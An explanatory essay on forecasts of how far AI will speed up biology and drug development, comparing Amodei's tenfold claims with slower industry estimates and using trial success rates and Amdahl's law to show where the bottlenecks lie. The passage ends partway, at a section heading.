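# How fast AI will accelerate biology: the claims, the limits and the evidence

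## What it would mean for biology to speed up

Leaders of AI companies expect AI to bring decades of biological and medical progress within about ten years. Many biologists and drug developers expect a much smaller gain, because most of the time spent and most of the expensive failures in medicine come after someone has a promising idea.

The rapid path is the view that AI will multiply the pace of biological and medical progress about tenfold within five to ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of this view. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his prediction that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. The gradual path is the view that AI will raise the pace by a modest factor, such as 1.5 to 3, over the same period. Even that would be a large change by historical standards, since ten years at three times the old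 pace would bring thirty years' worth of progress.

On their podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen trace the split to different views of what holds science back. People who expect AI to change everything tend to think science is short of good minds, so adding hundreds of millions of AI researchers to today's hundreds of thousands of human ones would transform the field. People who have worked on developing drugs more often point to the difficulty of measuring the human body without harming the person, and to the cost of running trials, making medicines and getting them to patients.

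### Understanding, discovery and treatment

"Progress in biology" can mean understanding why a cell or a disease behaves as it does. It can also mean discovering a new molecule, mechanism or technique, or developing a treatment that trials have shown to help patients. AI may speed up any one of these without speeding up the others much.

The ambiguity is a serious problem when a company announces a number. In 2026 Anthropic presented a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by two specialists in drug regulation, points out that if the factor held for the whole route from idea to pharmacy, a process of 10 to 15 years would shrink to little more than one. They do not expect it to hold, because AI does little to shorten the work of showing that a medicine helps patients at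 a dose they can tolerate.

Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus, shows how wide the gap between understanding a disease and treating it can be. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a protein, which is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as driving chemical reactions, passing on signals and letting substances in and out. An error in a gene can leave the cell with a misshapen version of its protein, or without that protein.

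Researchers identified the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, according to the Lasker Foundation, which gave a 2025 medical award for the treatment that eventually followed. Almost 90% of patients carry the same mutation, which removes a single amino acid from the gene's protein, CFTR. By 1991 Michael Welsh's laboratory at the University of Iowa had shown that CFTR is a channel through which chloride leaves the cell. In 1992 the laboratory reported that the common faulty version still worked, though poorly, once it reached the cell's surface. Normally it never got there, because the cell recognised the misfolded protein and destroyed it.

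Within three years, researchers knew what was broken and had reason to hope that a drug could fix it, but treatment took much longer. They first tried to replace the gene itself, and ten years later that effort was floundering. In 1998 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation approached Aurora Biosciences, a company with a fast way of testing chemicals on living cells. Its staff tested more than a million compounds in two years. Fewer than 100 showed confirmed activity, about 15 survived further tests, and chemists then made thousands of variants of those. The first resulting drug, ivacaftor, won US approval in 2012. Singer and Budinger (2025) note in *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award recognizing transformative treatments* that it suited only about 1 patient in 20. Trikafta, a combination of three drugs that works for the common error, followed in 2019, and more than 90% of the 40,000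 Americans with the disease can now take one of these drugs.

A working understanding came 3 years after the gene was found, a drug for a few patients after 23 years, and a drug for most patients after 30. The million-compound search, the step that seems best suited to AI, took two of those years. Better judgement in 1992 about which approach to try might have saved more time, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

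Researchers have also known for decades which gene causes Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, but no approved treatment slows it. The first could be a gene therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, aims to decide by May 1, 2027 whether to approve it, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

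Treatment can also come before understanding. Edward Jenner based his 1796 smallpox vaccine on the observation that people who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox, long before anyone knew what a virus was. The Chinese scientist Tu Youyou found the malaria drug artemisinin by searching more than 2,000 traditional recipes. Dattani and Trefethen add a recent case, xanomeline, which researchers tested against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s. It did little for memory but unexpectedly reduced hallucinations. In 2024, regulators approved it for schizophrenia in combination with a second drug that blocks its side effects in the gut. AI therefore does not have to explain a disease before it helps to treat it. In each of these cases, though, someone still had to test the treatment on people.

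### From a question to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a hypothesis, for instance that blocking a certain protein would slow a certain disease. Researchers test it in cells and then in animals, perhaps by switching off a gene and watching what changes. The pace of this work depends on how fast the cells and animals grow. McCarty points out that a human cell divides about once a day, and that the routine job of copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week.

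If the hypothesis survives, the team chooses a target, which is the molecule (usually a protein) that the drug should act on. For Trikafta, the target was the faulty CFTR channel. A drug can hit its target and still do nothing for the patient if the target doesn't drive the disease. It can also do harm elsewhere in the body. Xanomeline calmed hallucinations by acting on receptors in the brain, but it also caused vomiting because the gut has very similar receptors.

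Chemists then look for a molecule, either by screening large collections of compounds, as Aurora did, or by designing a candidate on a computer. They adjust it until the body absorbs it, keeps it long enough and tolerates it. Before a trial in people can start, the FDA asks for toxicity data and results from animal studies, although US law now permits some non-animal methods in place of the animal studies.

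Animal studies do not reliably predict what will happen in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), a systematic review of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, covers 1,257 studies, one in five of which led to a human trial. The reviewers could establish the outcome for 83 drug therapies. Only 3 were clear successes (new drugs that regulators approved for the purpose tested in the animals), and another 4 succeeded with caveats. Acute injury may be an unusually hard field, so this success rate does not carry over to medicine as a whole.

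Trials in people then run in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety. Phase II tests for first evidence of an effect in up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. Phase III has to confirm the effect in about 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years, according to MedShadow's *Clinical Research Phase Studies*. The developer then applies for approval. The FDA's review typically takes 10 months, or 6 for drugs it prioritizes.

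Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. The table shows success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The last column shows how many of 100 hypothetical drugs starting Phase I would remain at each stage.

| Stage | What the drug has to show | Share that succeed | Left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Mainly safety | 47% | 47 |
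| Phase II | First evidence of an effect | 28% | 13.2 |
| Phase III | Confirmation in many patients | 55% | 7.2 |
| Regulatory review | Benefits that justify the risks | 92% | 6.7 |

Phase II has the lowest success rate of any phase, and it is where many drugs are first tested for whether their target matters in humans. The data cover 10,954 programmes, each a drug paired with a disease, and the overall success rate was 7.9% three years earlier, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. An analysis published in 2014 found a rate of 10.4% (Chancellor, 2024). Industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as in the year before, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*.

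Some of these failures are commercial. Companies abandon drugs that would enter a crowded market, and Norstella counts this among the reasons for the decline. But most are biological. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 publications dating back to 1963 and attribute about 77% of failures to the drug itself, because it did not work, it did harm, or the body handled it badly. Several of the authors belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it. In *Six decades of evidence*, they answer a critic who offered other explanations, including the industry's economics and poor decisions during clinical development. That dispute is about why drugs fail to work in patients and does not change the overall count of failures.

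On average, about 90% of drugs entering trials failed in the 1960s. The rate fell to roughly 80% in the 1980s but was back at 91% in the 2010s, even though gene sequencing, laboratory robots and cheap computing had arrived by then. Companies may have used the new tools to attack harder diseases, which would hide an improvement. Norstella makes a similar point about the recent decline in success rates. We can't tell from the historical data how much of the failure rate this explains.

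### Two kinds of AI

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, does essentially one thing, which is to predict a protein's folded shape from the order of its amino acids. It cannot read a paper or suggest a disease to study. DeepMind trained it on shapes that experimenters had already worked out.

A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text, computer code and other data, and has many uses. It works as an agent when it plans and carries out many steps using software tools, with little human direction. A biologist might ask an agent to find a drug target for a disease. The agent could search the literature, run AlphaFold to predict the shape of a likely protein, write a program to rank molecules that might fit it, and draft instructions for a laboratory test.

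A single-task model can transform a step that has good training data, but the next step then becomes the slow one. The rapid path depends more on agents, because they could in principle do any of a scientist's desk work. Neither kind of AI makes human cells divide faster, and researchers testing whether a treatment helps patients live longer still have to follow those patients long enough to find out.

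### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of finished results, such as approved drugs, per year.

Drugs have recently been taking longer to get through clinical development. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for 2025. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an IQVIA executive gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the increase in 2025 reversed the improvement of the previous two years. One Phase II and one Phase III trial, both at the long end of the usual range, take six years in total. Much of the remaining time goes on Phase I, extra trials, regulatory review and waiting between trials. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9. Filipova and colleagues put the whole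 route, including laboratory research, at more than 13 years on average.

Throughput, by contrast, rose in 2025. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide, more than in 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. The two trends are compatible because most of those drugs had entered human trials years earlier.

A tenfold reduction in latency would take a drug from its first human trial to approval in one year, compared with roughly three to seven years on the gradual path, where the gain is a factor of 1.5 to 3. A tenfold gain in throughput would mean nearly 800 launches a year, compared with about 120 to 240 on the gradual path. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years, based on the drugs already in late trials and past success rates.

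AI could greatly raise throughput without reducing latency. If the success rate in Phase II doubled from 28% to 56% and nothing else changed, twice as many drugs would reach patients, but each would still take ten years. At that pace, even a large number of better drugs entering Phase I at the end of 2026 would not reach pharmacies until around 2036.

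## What the forecasters expect and why

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) makes the fullest case for the rapid path. Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, accepts that individual experiments will stay slow. His main claim is that AI will increase the rate of important discoveries by thinking of better experiments and running many of them in parallel.

### Amodei's argument

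The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin only once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote in 2024 that such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and then set the question of timing aside.

Amodei next argues that extra intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply, just as more pilots help little in an air force short of planes. Biology has several such limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take days or months, and studies in people take years. Data are plentiful but often unclear. The protein measurements Amodei once collected, for example, did not show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. The body's chemical processes are so entangled that researchers struggle to change one and predict the result. The bureaucracy around clinical trials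 then adds further delays.

Sceptics cite much the same limits as Amodei, but he thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around most of them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals.

That is why Amodei insists that AI will be more than a tool for analysing data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that does everything a scientist does, including choosing the question, designing the experiment and inventing new ways of measuring. For the physical work, it would control laboratory robots or tell people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. Many biologists expect little from AI because no analysis can make up for bad measurements, but a virtual biologist could collect better data.

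Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring living things or changing them precisely, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. His favourite example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. Thousands of laboratories can use such a tool on problems its inventors never considered.

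Amodei thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often if the field had many more talented, creative researchers. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone saw that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects also tend to start small and cheap, so a lack of money probably didn't hold them up. Most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams, or many copies of an AI, could pursue them at once, and Amodei believes hundreds remain to be made.

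Amodei's estimate of ten times the usual rate, kept up for 5 to 10 years, gives 50 to 100 years of progress. He stops at ten because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them before they get things right. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. In the terms used here, he thinks there is a minimum latency but perhaps no limit on throughput.

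New techniques still have to become treatments. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and a study must be huge to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. A drug with a large effect needs less testing and is approved sooner. He cites the COVID vaccines, which took nine months, and assumes a drug will take roughly a year from start to finish. He also expects the new treatments to reach patients, because medicines that work generally come into use.

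The one-year figure suits a vaccine in a pandemic, when many people catch the disease within weeks, but it suits cancer drugs much less well. A trial that tests whether patients stay in remission for five years takes at least five years, however good the drug is. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes the general point in the AI publication Transformer that improving a drug's odds of working does not speed up proving that it works.

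### The premise that carries the most weight

Most of Amodei's argument depends on the claim that more talent would make major discoveries ten times as frequent. If it only made them twice as frequent, his reasoning would imply gradual progress.

Making major discoveries ten times as frequent would not by itself make overall progress ten times as fast. If they account for half of progress and everything else continues at its current pace, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. If they account for 80%, it would be 8.2 times as fast. Amodei closes this gap by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. Cystic fibrosis fits this claim poorly, since 30 years passed between the discovery of the gene and a drug for most patients. He could fairly answer that AI would have sped up the work in between too.

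Amodei's evidence for the tenfold figure is suggestive but thin. Some people make several major discoveries, perhaps because they are unusually able, or perhaps because a first success brings them money, equipment and the best students. The delays also have more than one possible explanation. Amodei notes that the scientific community often failed to support promising work for years, including the work behind mRNA vaccines. In such cases someone had already had the idea, but others would not back it. More intelligence helps there only if it also makes good ideas easier to recognise, or cheap enough to pursue without anyone's permission.

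CRISPR is also a case chosen with hindsight. A fairer test would take a full list of major techniques and measure how long each one took to appear after the necessary knowledge and equipment existed. If the typical gap was a decade or more, better thinking could have saved a lot of time, but if it was only a year or two, then experiments and equipment limited the pace.

Researchers could also train an AI model only on papers from before a given discovery and see whether it proposes the idea. This would test only the thinking, not the laboratory work. The most direct test is to count new techniques as they appear. If Amodei is right, within a few years of powerful AI arriving, biologists should be adopting something like ten tools a year as important as CRISPR, up from one. This count would rise long before any statistics on cures, although it would lag a little behind the inventions themselves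 because laboratories need time to find out which tools are useful.

A virtual biologist would also face practical problems. McCarty, who wrote his essay as a response to Amodei's, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing in Rodriques's London laboratory. His team took six months to find that a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily residue that nobody had told it to look for. McCarty broadly accepts Amodei's list of limits but thinks Amodei passes too quickly over the tools needed to overcome them. McCarty thinks AI will speed up biology but sees a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers must first make experiments faster and learn to measure cells better, partly to produce the data that the AI needs.

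### What Amodei and other AI leaders have said since

On August 15, 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world." He added that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" will change their minds (Constantin, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, 2026).

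The admission is consistent with the essay, which predicted results only after powerful AI arrives, but it means the forecast still rests more on argument than on results.

On September 23 he made another forecast, that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The occasion was the discovery by Anthropic's model Claude of a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it does, it is the kind of discovery that must happen many times for his argument to hold.

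Amodei made his boldest statement on November 10, when he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors, writing of "potentially curing" such diseases, as Constantin notes in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). When the shares began trading on November 19, Amodei repeated that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of progress into a decade. He also said that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials would still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

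The forecast date is no later than it was in October 2024, when Amodei wrote that an aggressive timeline would bring the full list of cures in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also means by 2036. But the claim in the video is stronger than the one about a century of progress, because nobody knows whether a hundred years of ordinary research would end mental illness, and a disease becomes a relic only after the cure has reached nearly everyone who needs it.

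Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded the AI drug development company Isomorphic Labs and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has named a similar period. In an interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on April 20, 2025, he said that AI might one day help to cure all disease. He said the end of disease was within reach: "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." People often drop the "maybe" when they repeat his forecast. Sam Altman of OpenAI was vaguer still in September 2025, when he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer. Neither man gave step-by-step reasoning that readers could check, as Amodei did in his essay.

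### The slower forecasts

The most specific forecast from the drug industry comes from Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. In an interview with the *Financial Times* on November 23, 2026, he disagreed with the prediction that AI will cure cancer within five to ten years. *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Novartis expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8 within a decade. The company also hopes that 12% of the drugs entering human trials will succeed, up from 8%.

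Novartis already uses AI in many parts of its work. The largest savings so far have come before human trials, in a stage that normally takes about four years and that AI can shorten by up to two. To save four years overall, Novartis must also cut at least two years from the remaining eight, where AI has helped least.

Narasimhan's main reason is that researchers understand little of what happens in the human body, which he estimates at about 5%. He argues that people understand far more about computer code and language, so AI models can learn those subjects better and predict them more reliably.

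Nobody has a complete list of the body's processes, so the 5% figure is an impression. Doctors have often treated or prevented diseases they did not understand, as Jenner did with smallpox. But when the body is poorly understood, nobody can confidently predict how a new drug will behave in a patient, so companies have to run trials.

Other people in medicine reacted similarly to Amodei's November video. Dave Ricks, who heads the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that Amodei's prediction would be amazing but was unlikely to come true. He argued that biology is still largely unmapped and that getting proof from human trials takes the longest. He expects progress to be "steady and incremental". The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, called the ten-year goal impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects these replies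 and others. It shows that some people who like the technology doubt the timeline, but not how common that view is, because Marcus is a prominent critic of AI companies and picked posts that agreed with him. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, also called the timeline impossible.

The forecasters have competing financial interests. Amodei was selling shares. Narasimhan runs an established drug company, which might welcome slower change, but he also helps to oversee Anthropic, and Novartis works with Isomorphic Labs. His forecast does at least run against the interests of one of his own positions.

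People often reply to the sceptics that experts underestimate technologies that improve exponentially, because they judge AI by the models they have used, which are soon out of date. Amodei similarly wrote that the changes would surprise everyone except the small community that saw powerful AI coming. There is some truth in this. A structural biologist quoted by Transformer looked at DeepMind's newly released protein structures in 2021 and felt that everything he had been working on was "just … done".

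But the reply is about how good AI will become, while the sceptics' main objection is about missing data. Transformer grants that superhuman AI could choose better experiments and find patterns in forgotten data. Such AI still could not learn from measurements that nobody has taken. For example, researchers take samples to see how a tumour becomes resistant to a drug, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so each sample shows only one moment in the process.

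Amodei concedes that past experience gives the doubters some support. Over the past 30 years, he writes, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have moved into biology and succeeded there, but they haven't transformed the field as people first hoped. He argues that they brought better analysis, whereas powerful AI would do all of a biologist's work.

### The forecasts in the same units

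The table compares the numerical forecasts. Amodei gives no baseline for drug development time, so his row uses Narasimhan's average of 12 years.

| Forecaster | What changes | Now | Forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Major discoveries a year | About 1 | 10 or more | 10 times or more |
| Amodei | Time to develop a drug that works very well | 12 years | About 1 year | About 12 times |
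| Narasimhan | Average time to develop a drug | 12 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Narasimhan | Share of drugs entering human trials that succeed | 8% | 12% | 1.5 times |

At an 8% success rate, a company has to put between 12 and 13 drugs into human trials for each one that succeeds, compared with between 8 and 9 at 12%. If the number of drugs entering trials stayed the same, Narasimhan's higher success rate would raise the number of new drugs worldwide from 79 in 2025 to about 120 a year.

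Shorter projects could add to that, but only if companies used the time and money they saved to start more projects. If they reinvested all of it, the two improvements together would multiply output by 2.25, to nearly 180 new drugs a year. Both results fall within the gradual path. Narasimhan expects the improvements by the end of the decade, so the average gain until then would be smaller.

Part of the gap between Amodei's factor of ten and Narasimhan's factor of 1.5 comes from forecasting different things. Amodei's main number is for discoveries, while Narasimhan's numbers are for drugs. Amodei has in mind medicines so effective that their benefit is obvious, but Narasimhan is averaging over everything the industry develops, including many drugs that help only a little. Amodei's forecast also starts when powerful AI arrives, whereas Narasimhan's covers the next ten years. Laboratories could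 in principle make ten CRISPR-scale discoveries a year while the average drug still took eight years to develop.

*诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (赵, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Narasimhan still disagrees with the AI companies about how long it will take to fill the gaps in what people know about the body. He said that if researchers could convince regulators that they can predict a drug's behaviour in people, regulators might relax their requirements for trials, and AI could then speed up development a great deal. He doesn't expect that soon, and thinks companies will have to keep testing compounds in animals and then in people. He also thinks the truth probably lies between the hopes of the AI companies and the doubts of his own industry.

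Amodei sees the same solution. He hopes AI will produce animal tests, cell tests or simulations that predict human results more accurately, so that drugs need fewer rounds of trials. Both men therefore treat better prediction as the key to faster progress, but they disagree about when it will be good enough.

### Mathematics as a precedent

One comparison for Amodei's forecast is mathematics, where AI models solved several long-standing open problems in 2026, including some that specialists had worked on for decades.

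This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only speed up routine work. It also supports Amodei's belief that a mature field can still have many important results that someone clever enough could find.

But mathematical results are easier to check than most biological ones. A proof contains everything needed to check it, and a computer can verify every step once someone has written it in a formal language. An AI model can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures with little loss. Reasoning alone, however good, can't prove that a drug prolongs life. Researchers have to give the drug to patients and wait, and a failed attempt can take years and may harm the volunteers.

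Curing cancer is also a less clearly defined goal than solving an open problem in mathematics. A mathematical problem usually has an exact statement, so everyone can agree when someone has solved it. Transformer points out that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases. They affect different cells and parts of the body, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Some biological claims are more like mathematical ones in that they can be checked fairly quickly, such as whether a designed molecule sticks to its target. It takes longer to find out whether the molecule changes how cells behave, longer still to see whether it helps a sick animal, and longest to learn whether it extends patients' lives. AI should therefore have its largest effect on the claims that are quickest to test.

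The major discoveries in Amodei's argument are mostly techniques, many of which can also be tested quickly. Researchers can check whether a new gene editor cuts DNA in the right place without waiting for patients to recover. The precedent from mathematics therefore supports his forecast of ten times as many discoveries more strongly than his forecast that cancer and Alzheimer's will be gone by 2036.

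## How much faster research becomes when only some steps speed up

If AI speeds up only some steps of a research project, the other steps soon take up most of the time. Computer engineers met the same problem when they divided a program's work among many processors, because some parts of a program have to run in order. The engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, and Amdahl's law applies just as well to a laboratory.

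### Amdahl's law

Suppose a step takes up a share f of a project's time, and AI makes it s times faster. The step then takes f/s of the original time. A step that filled 40% of the project and becomes 100 times faster, for example, shrinks to 0.4% of the old total. Adding up what remains of every step gives the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The overall speed-up factor S is one divided by that sum:

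S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …) = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

Imagine a project that is 40% thinking (reading, planning, analysing data), 40% bench work and 20% unavoidable waiting, for instance while cells grow. These shares are only illustrative. Let thinking become 100 times faster and bench work 25 times faster, the highest factors that Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) use in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* Waiting does not speed up at all, so its factor is 1:

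S = 1 / (0.4/100 + 0.4/25 + 0.2/1) = 1 / (0.004 + 0.016 + 0.2) ≈ 4.5

Waiting now fills 91% of the project. Even if thinking and bench work took no time, the speed-up factor would only reach 5. The table covers different shares of waiting, with the rest of the time split equally between thinking and bench work.

| Waiting, as a share of the original time | Speed-up with thinking 100 times and bench work 25 times faster | Speed-up if both took no time |
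|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6 | 20 |
| 8% | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 2 |

On these assumptions, a project can become ten times faster only if waiting makes up less than about 8% of its original length. Drug development is far from meeting that condition. About 4 of Narasimhan's 12 years come before the first human trial, so an AI that did all the early work overnight would still leave 8 years, making the whole process only 1.5 times faster.

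### An estimate for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues, most of them at the Medical University of Vienna, tried to use realistic numbers in this kind of calculation. They divided a research project into nine tasks: gathering existing knowledge, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. They classed running the experiment as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

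They then searched the literature up to March 2025 for measurements of how much AI and automation had sped up such tasks, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most speedups were either low (below 3) or very high (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). Based on the low group, they assumed existing AI could deliver a speedup of 2 across the whole process. Based on the high group, they assumed a far more capable and independent AI might speed up cognitive tasks by a factor of 100 and physical tasks by a factor of 25.

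Their worked example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. The table gives the project's new length in months.

| | Experiments at today's speed | Experiments 2 times faster | Experiments 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive work at today's speed** | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
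| **Cognitive work 2 times faster** | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Cognitive work 100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

An AI that thinks 100 times faster but doesn't speed up laboratory work makes the project about three times as fast. Only the bottom right corner reaches a factor of ten, and that result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting takes three months. If waiting took six of the twelve experimental months, the project would take 6.5 months with the same AI, and the speedup would fall to a factor of 5.6.

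The team also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers online, each of whom had led or coordinated a project published in a prominent journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example. Running experiments took 20 of those months, publication nearly 14 and data analysis 12. Gathering existing knowledge, perhaps the task people most associate with AI, took 3 months.

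Most of the eight thought the highest speed-up factors were too high for core scientific work. All seven who answered thought so for designing experiments, and seven of eight thought so for forming hypotheses and for running experiments. They were more hopeful about writing and publishing papers. Six of the eight found a factor of 100 plausible or even too low for writing, and five did for publication.

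The researchers also rated twelve possible bottlenecks. The only one that all eight considered at least a moderate limit was how quickly the scientific community can absorb the new tools. They disagreed about the pace of biological processes, which three called a crucial limit and two called minor or insignificant. How much this pace limits research presumably depends largely on the project. One respondent had to draw blood from 200 people, and another had to look for an effect three months after an intervention. Three called the available data a crucial limit, and three said the same of the need for a human to be accountable. Five thought AI's need for strategic direction from people would matter little.

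The worked example is probably too generous because it counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive work that AI could do 100 times faster, when most of that time is spent waiting in queues. The study cites evidence that peer review takes 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a round. AI can shorten the six hours, but journals would have to reorganise to cut the rest of the wait. If AI made only the reading, planning, analysis, interpretation and writing 100 times faster, the eight researchers' projects would have taken 36 months instead of 72. Preprints reduce the harm from publication delays, since other scientists can read them months before the journal version appears.

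### How solid the speed-up figures are

The factor of 100 for cognitive work is based on three measurements. One AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes 10 to 40 hours. Another compared gene activity between samples in 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. A third completed a computational research project in about 8 hours instead of the usual 7 to 14 weeks. All of this work was done on a computer, so it doesn't show that a biology project with real experiments can be finished 100 times faster.

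The speedup figures for physical work are of several kinds. A robot carried out 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days, and a person might need half a day for each, which gives a factor of about 40. But the robot handled 16 samples at a time and ran around the clock, so this is mainly a gain in throughput, and a single experiment may not have finished much sooner. Another study supplies three of the 20 figures. Its protein-engineering project went one to two times faster in practice, and the study calculates that better planning would raise this to between three and six, and uninterrupted operation to between 15 and 50. One factor of 100 comes from a PhD student who reported repeating years of earlier work in a week.

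Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs automated experiments for customers, says its own data show that it produces publishable data 90 times faster than a traditional laboratory but only halves the time to publication, from about two years to one. This is roughly what one would expect from Amdahl's law.

The factor of 2 for existing AI is weak for different reasons. Several of the figures behind it come from consulting, office writing and programming, and one of those is GitHub's own measurement of its coding assistant. The review also stopped in March 2025, before the AI agents of 2026. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two newer systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, that did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. A factor of 2 is therefore probably too low for those tasks today. Even so, gathering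 knowledge and forming hypotheses took less than 7 of the 72 months in the eight researchers' projects. If both had taken no time, the projects would have been only 1.1 times as fast.

Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is patchy and that publications may favour impressive results. They deliberately leave out any gains from replacing experiments with computer simulation or from using AI to choose experiments so well that researchers need fewer of them. Their estimate of a tenfold gain therefore applies to research done roughly as it is now, and AI that changed the methods could produce a larger one.

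### Faster drugs and more drugs

Shortening projects gets results to people sooner but does little to increase the number of results. For example, if 100 drugs enter an industry's pipeline every year, each takes 12 years and 8% succeed, then 8 new drugs reach patients annually. If every drug that enters from year 1 onwards takes only 8 years, the first of these arrive in year 9, alongside slower drugs that entered four years before them. Approvals double to 16 a year for four years, then fall back to 8 in year 13 because no slow drugs remain.

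Suppose instead that drugs still take 12 years but 12% of the new entrants succeed. Approvals don't change until year 13, when they rise to 12 a year and stay there.

| | Years 1 to 8 | Years 9 to 12 | Year 13 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 a year | 8 a year | 8 a year |
| Route takes 8 years instead of 12 | 8 a year | 16 a year | 8 a year |
| Success rate is 12% instead of 8% | 8 a year | 8 a year | 12 a year |
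| Both | 8 a year | 20 a year | 12 a year |

The shorter route produces 32 extra approvals in total, which the higher success rate matches only in year 20 and then exceeds by more each year. Anyone who compared the two improvements after only ten years would therefore pick the one that produces fewer drugs in the long run.

The calculation assumes that companies keep starting 100 drugs a year. If each drug takes 12 years, 1,200 are in progress at any time. Cutting that to 8 years reduces the number to 800. If companies kept 1,200 in progress, they could start 150 a year, and each year's 150 would also eventually lead to 12 approvals.

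Success rates have a large effect because they multiply across stages. Szalay, writing for the OECD, estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step of drug discovery would halve a project's total cost. The clinical success rates for 2014 to 2023 give a similar result. If a fifth fewer drugs failed at each stage, Phase II success would rise only from 28% to 42%, but the share of Phase I drugs that reached approval would rise from 6.7% to 14.6%. Szalay makes an exception for the earliest phases, where running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often.

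### When each discovery builds on the last

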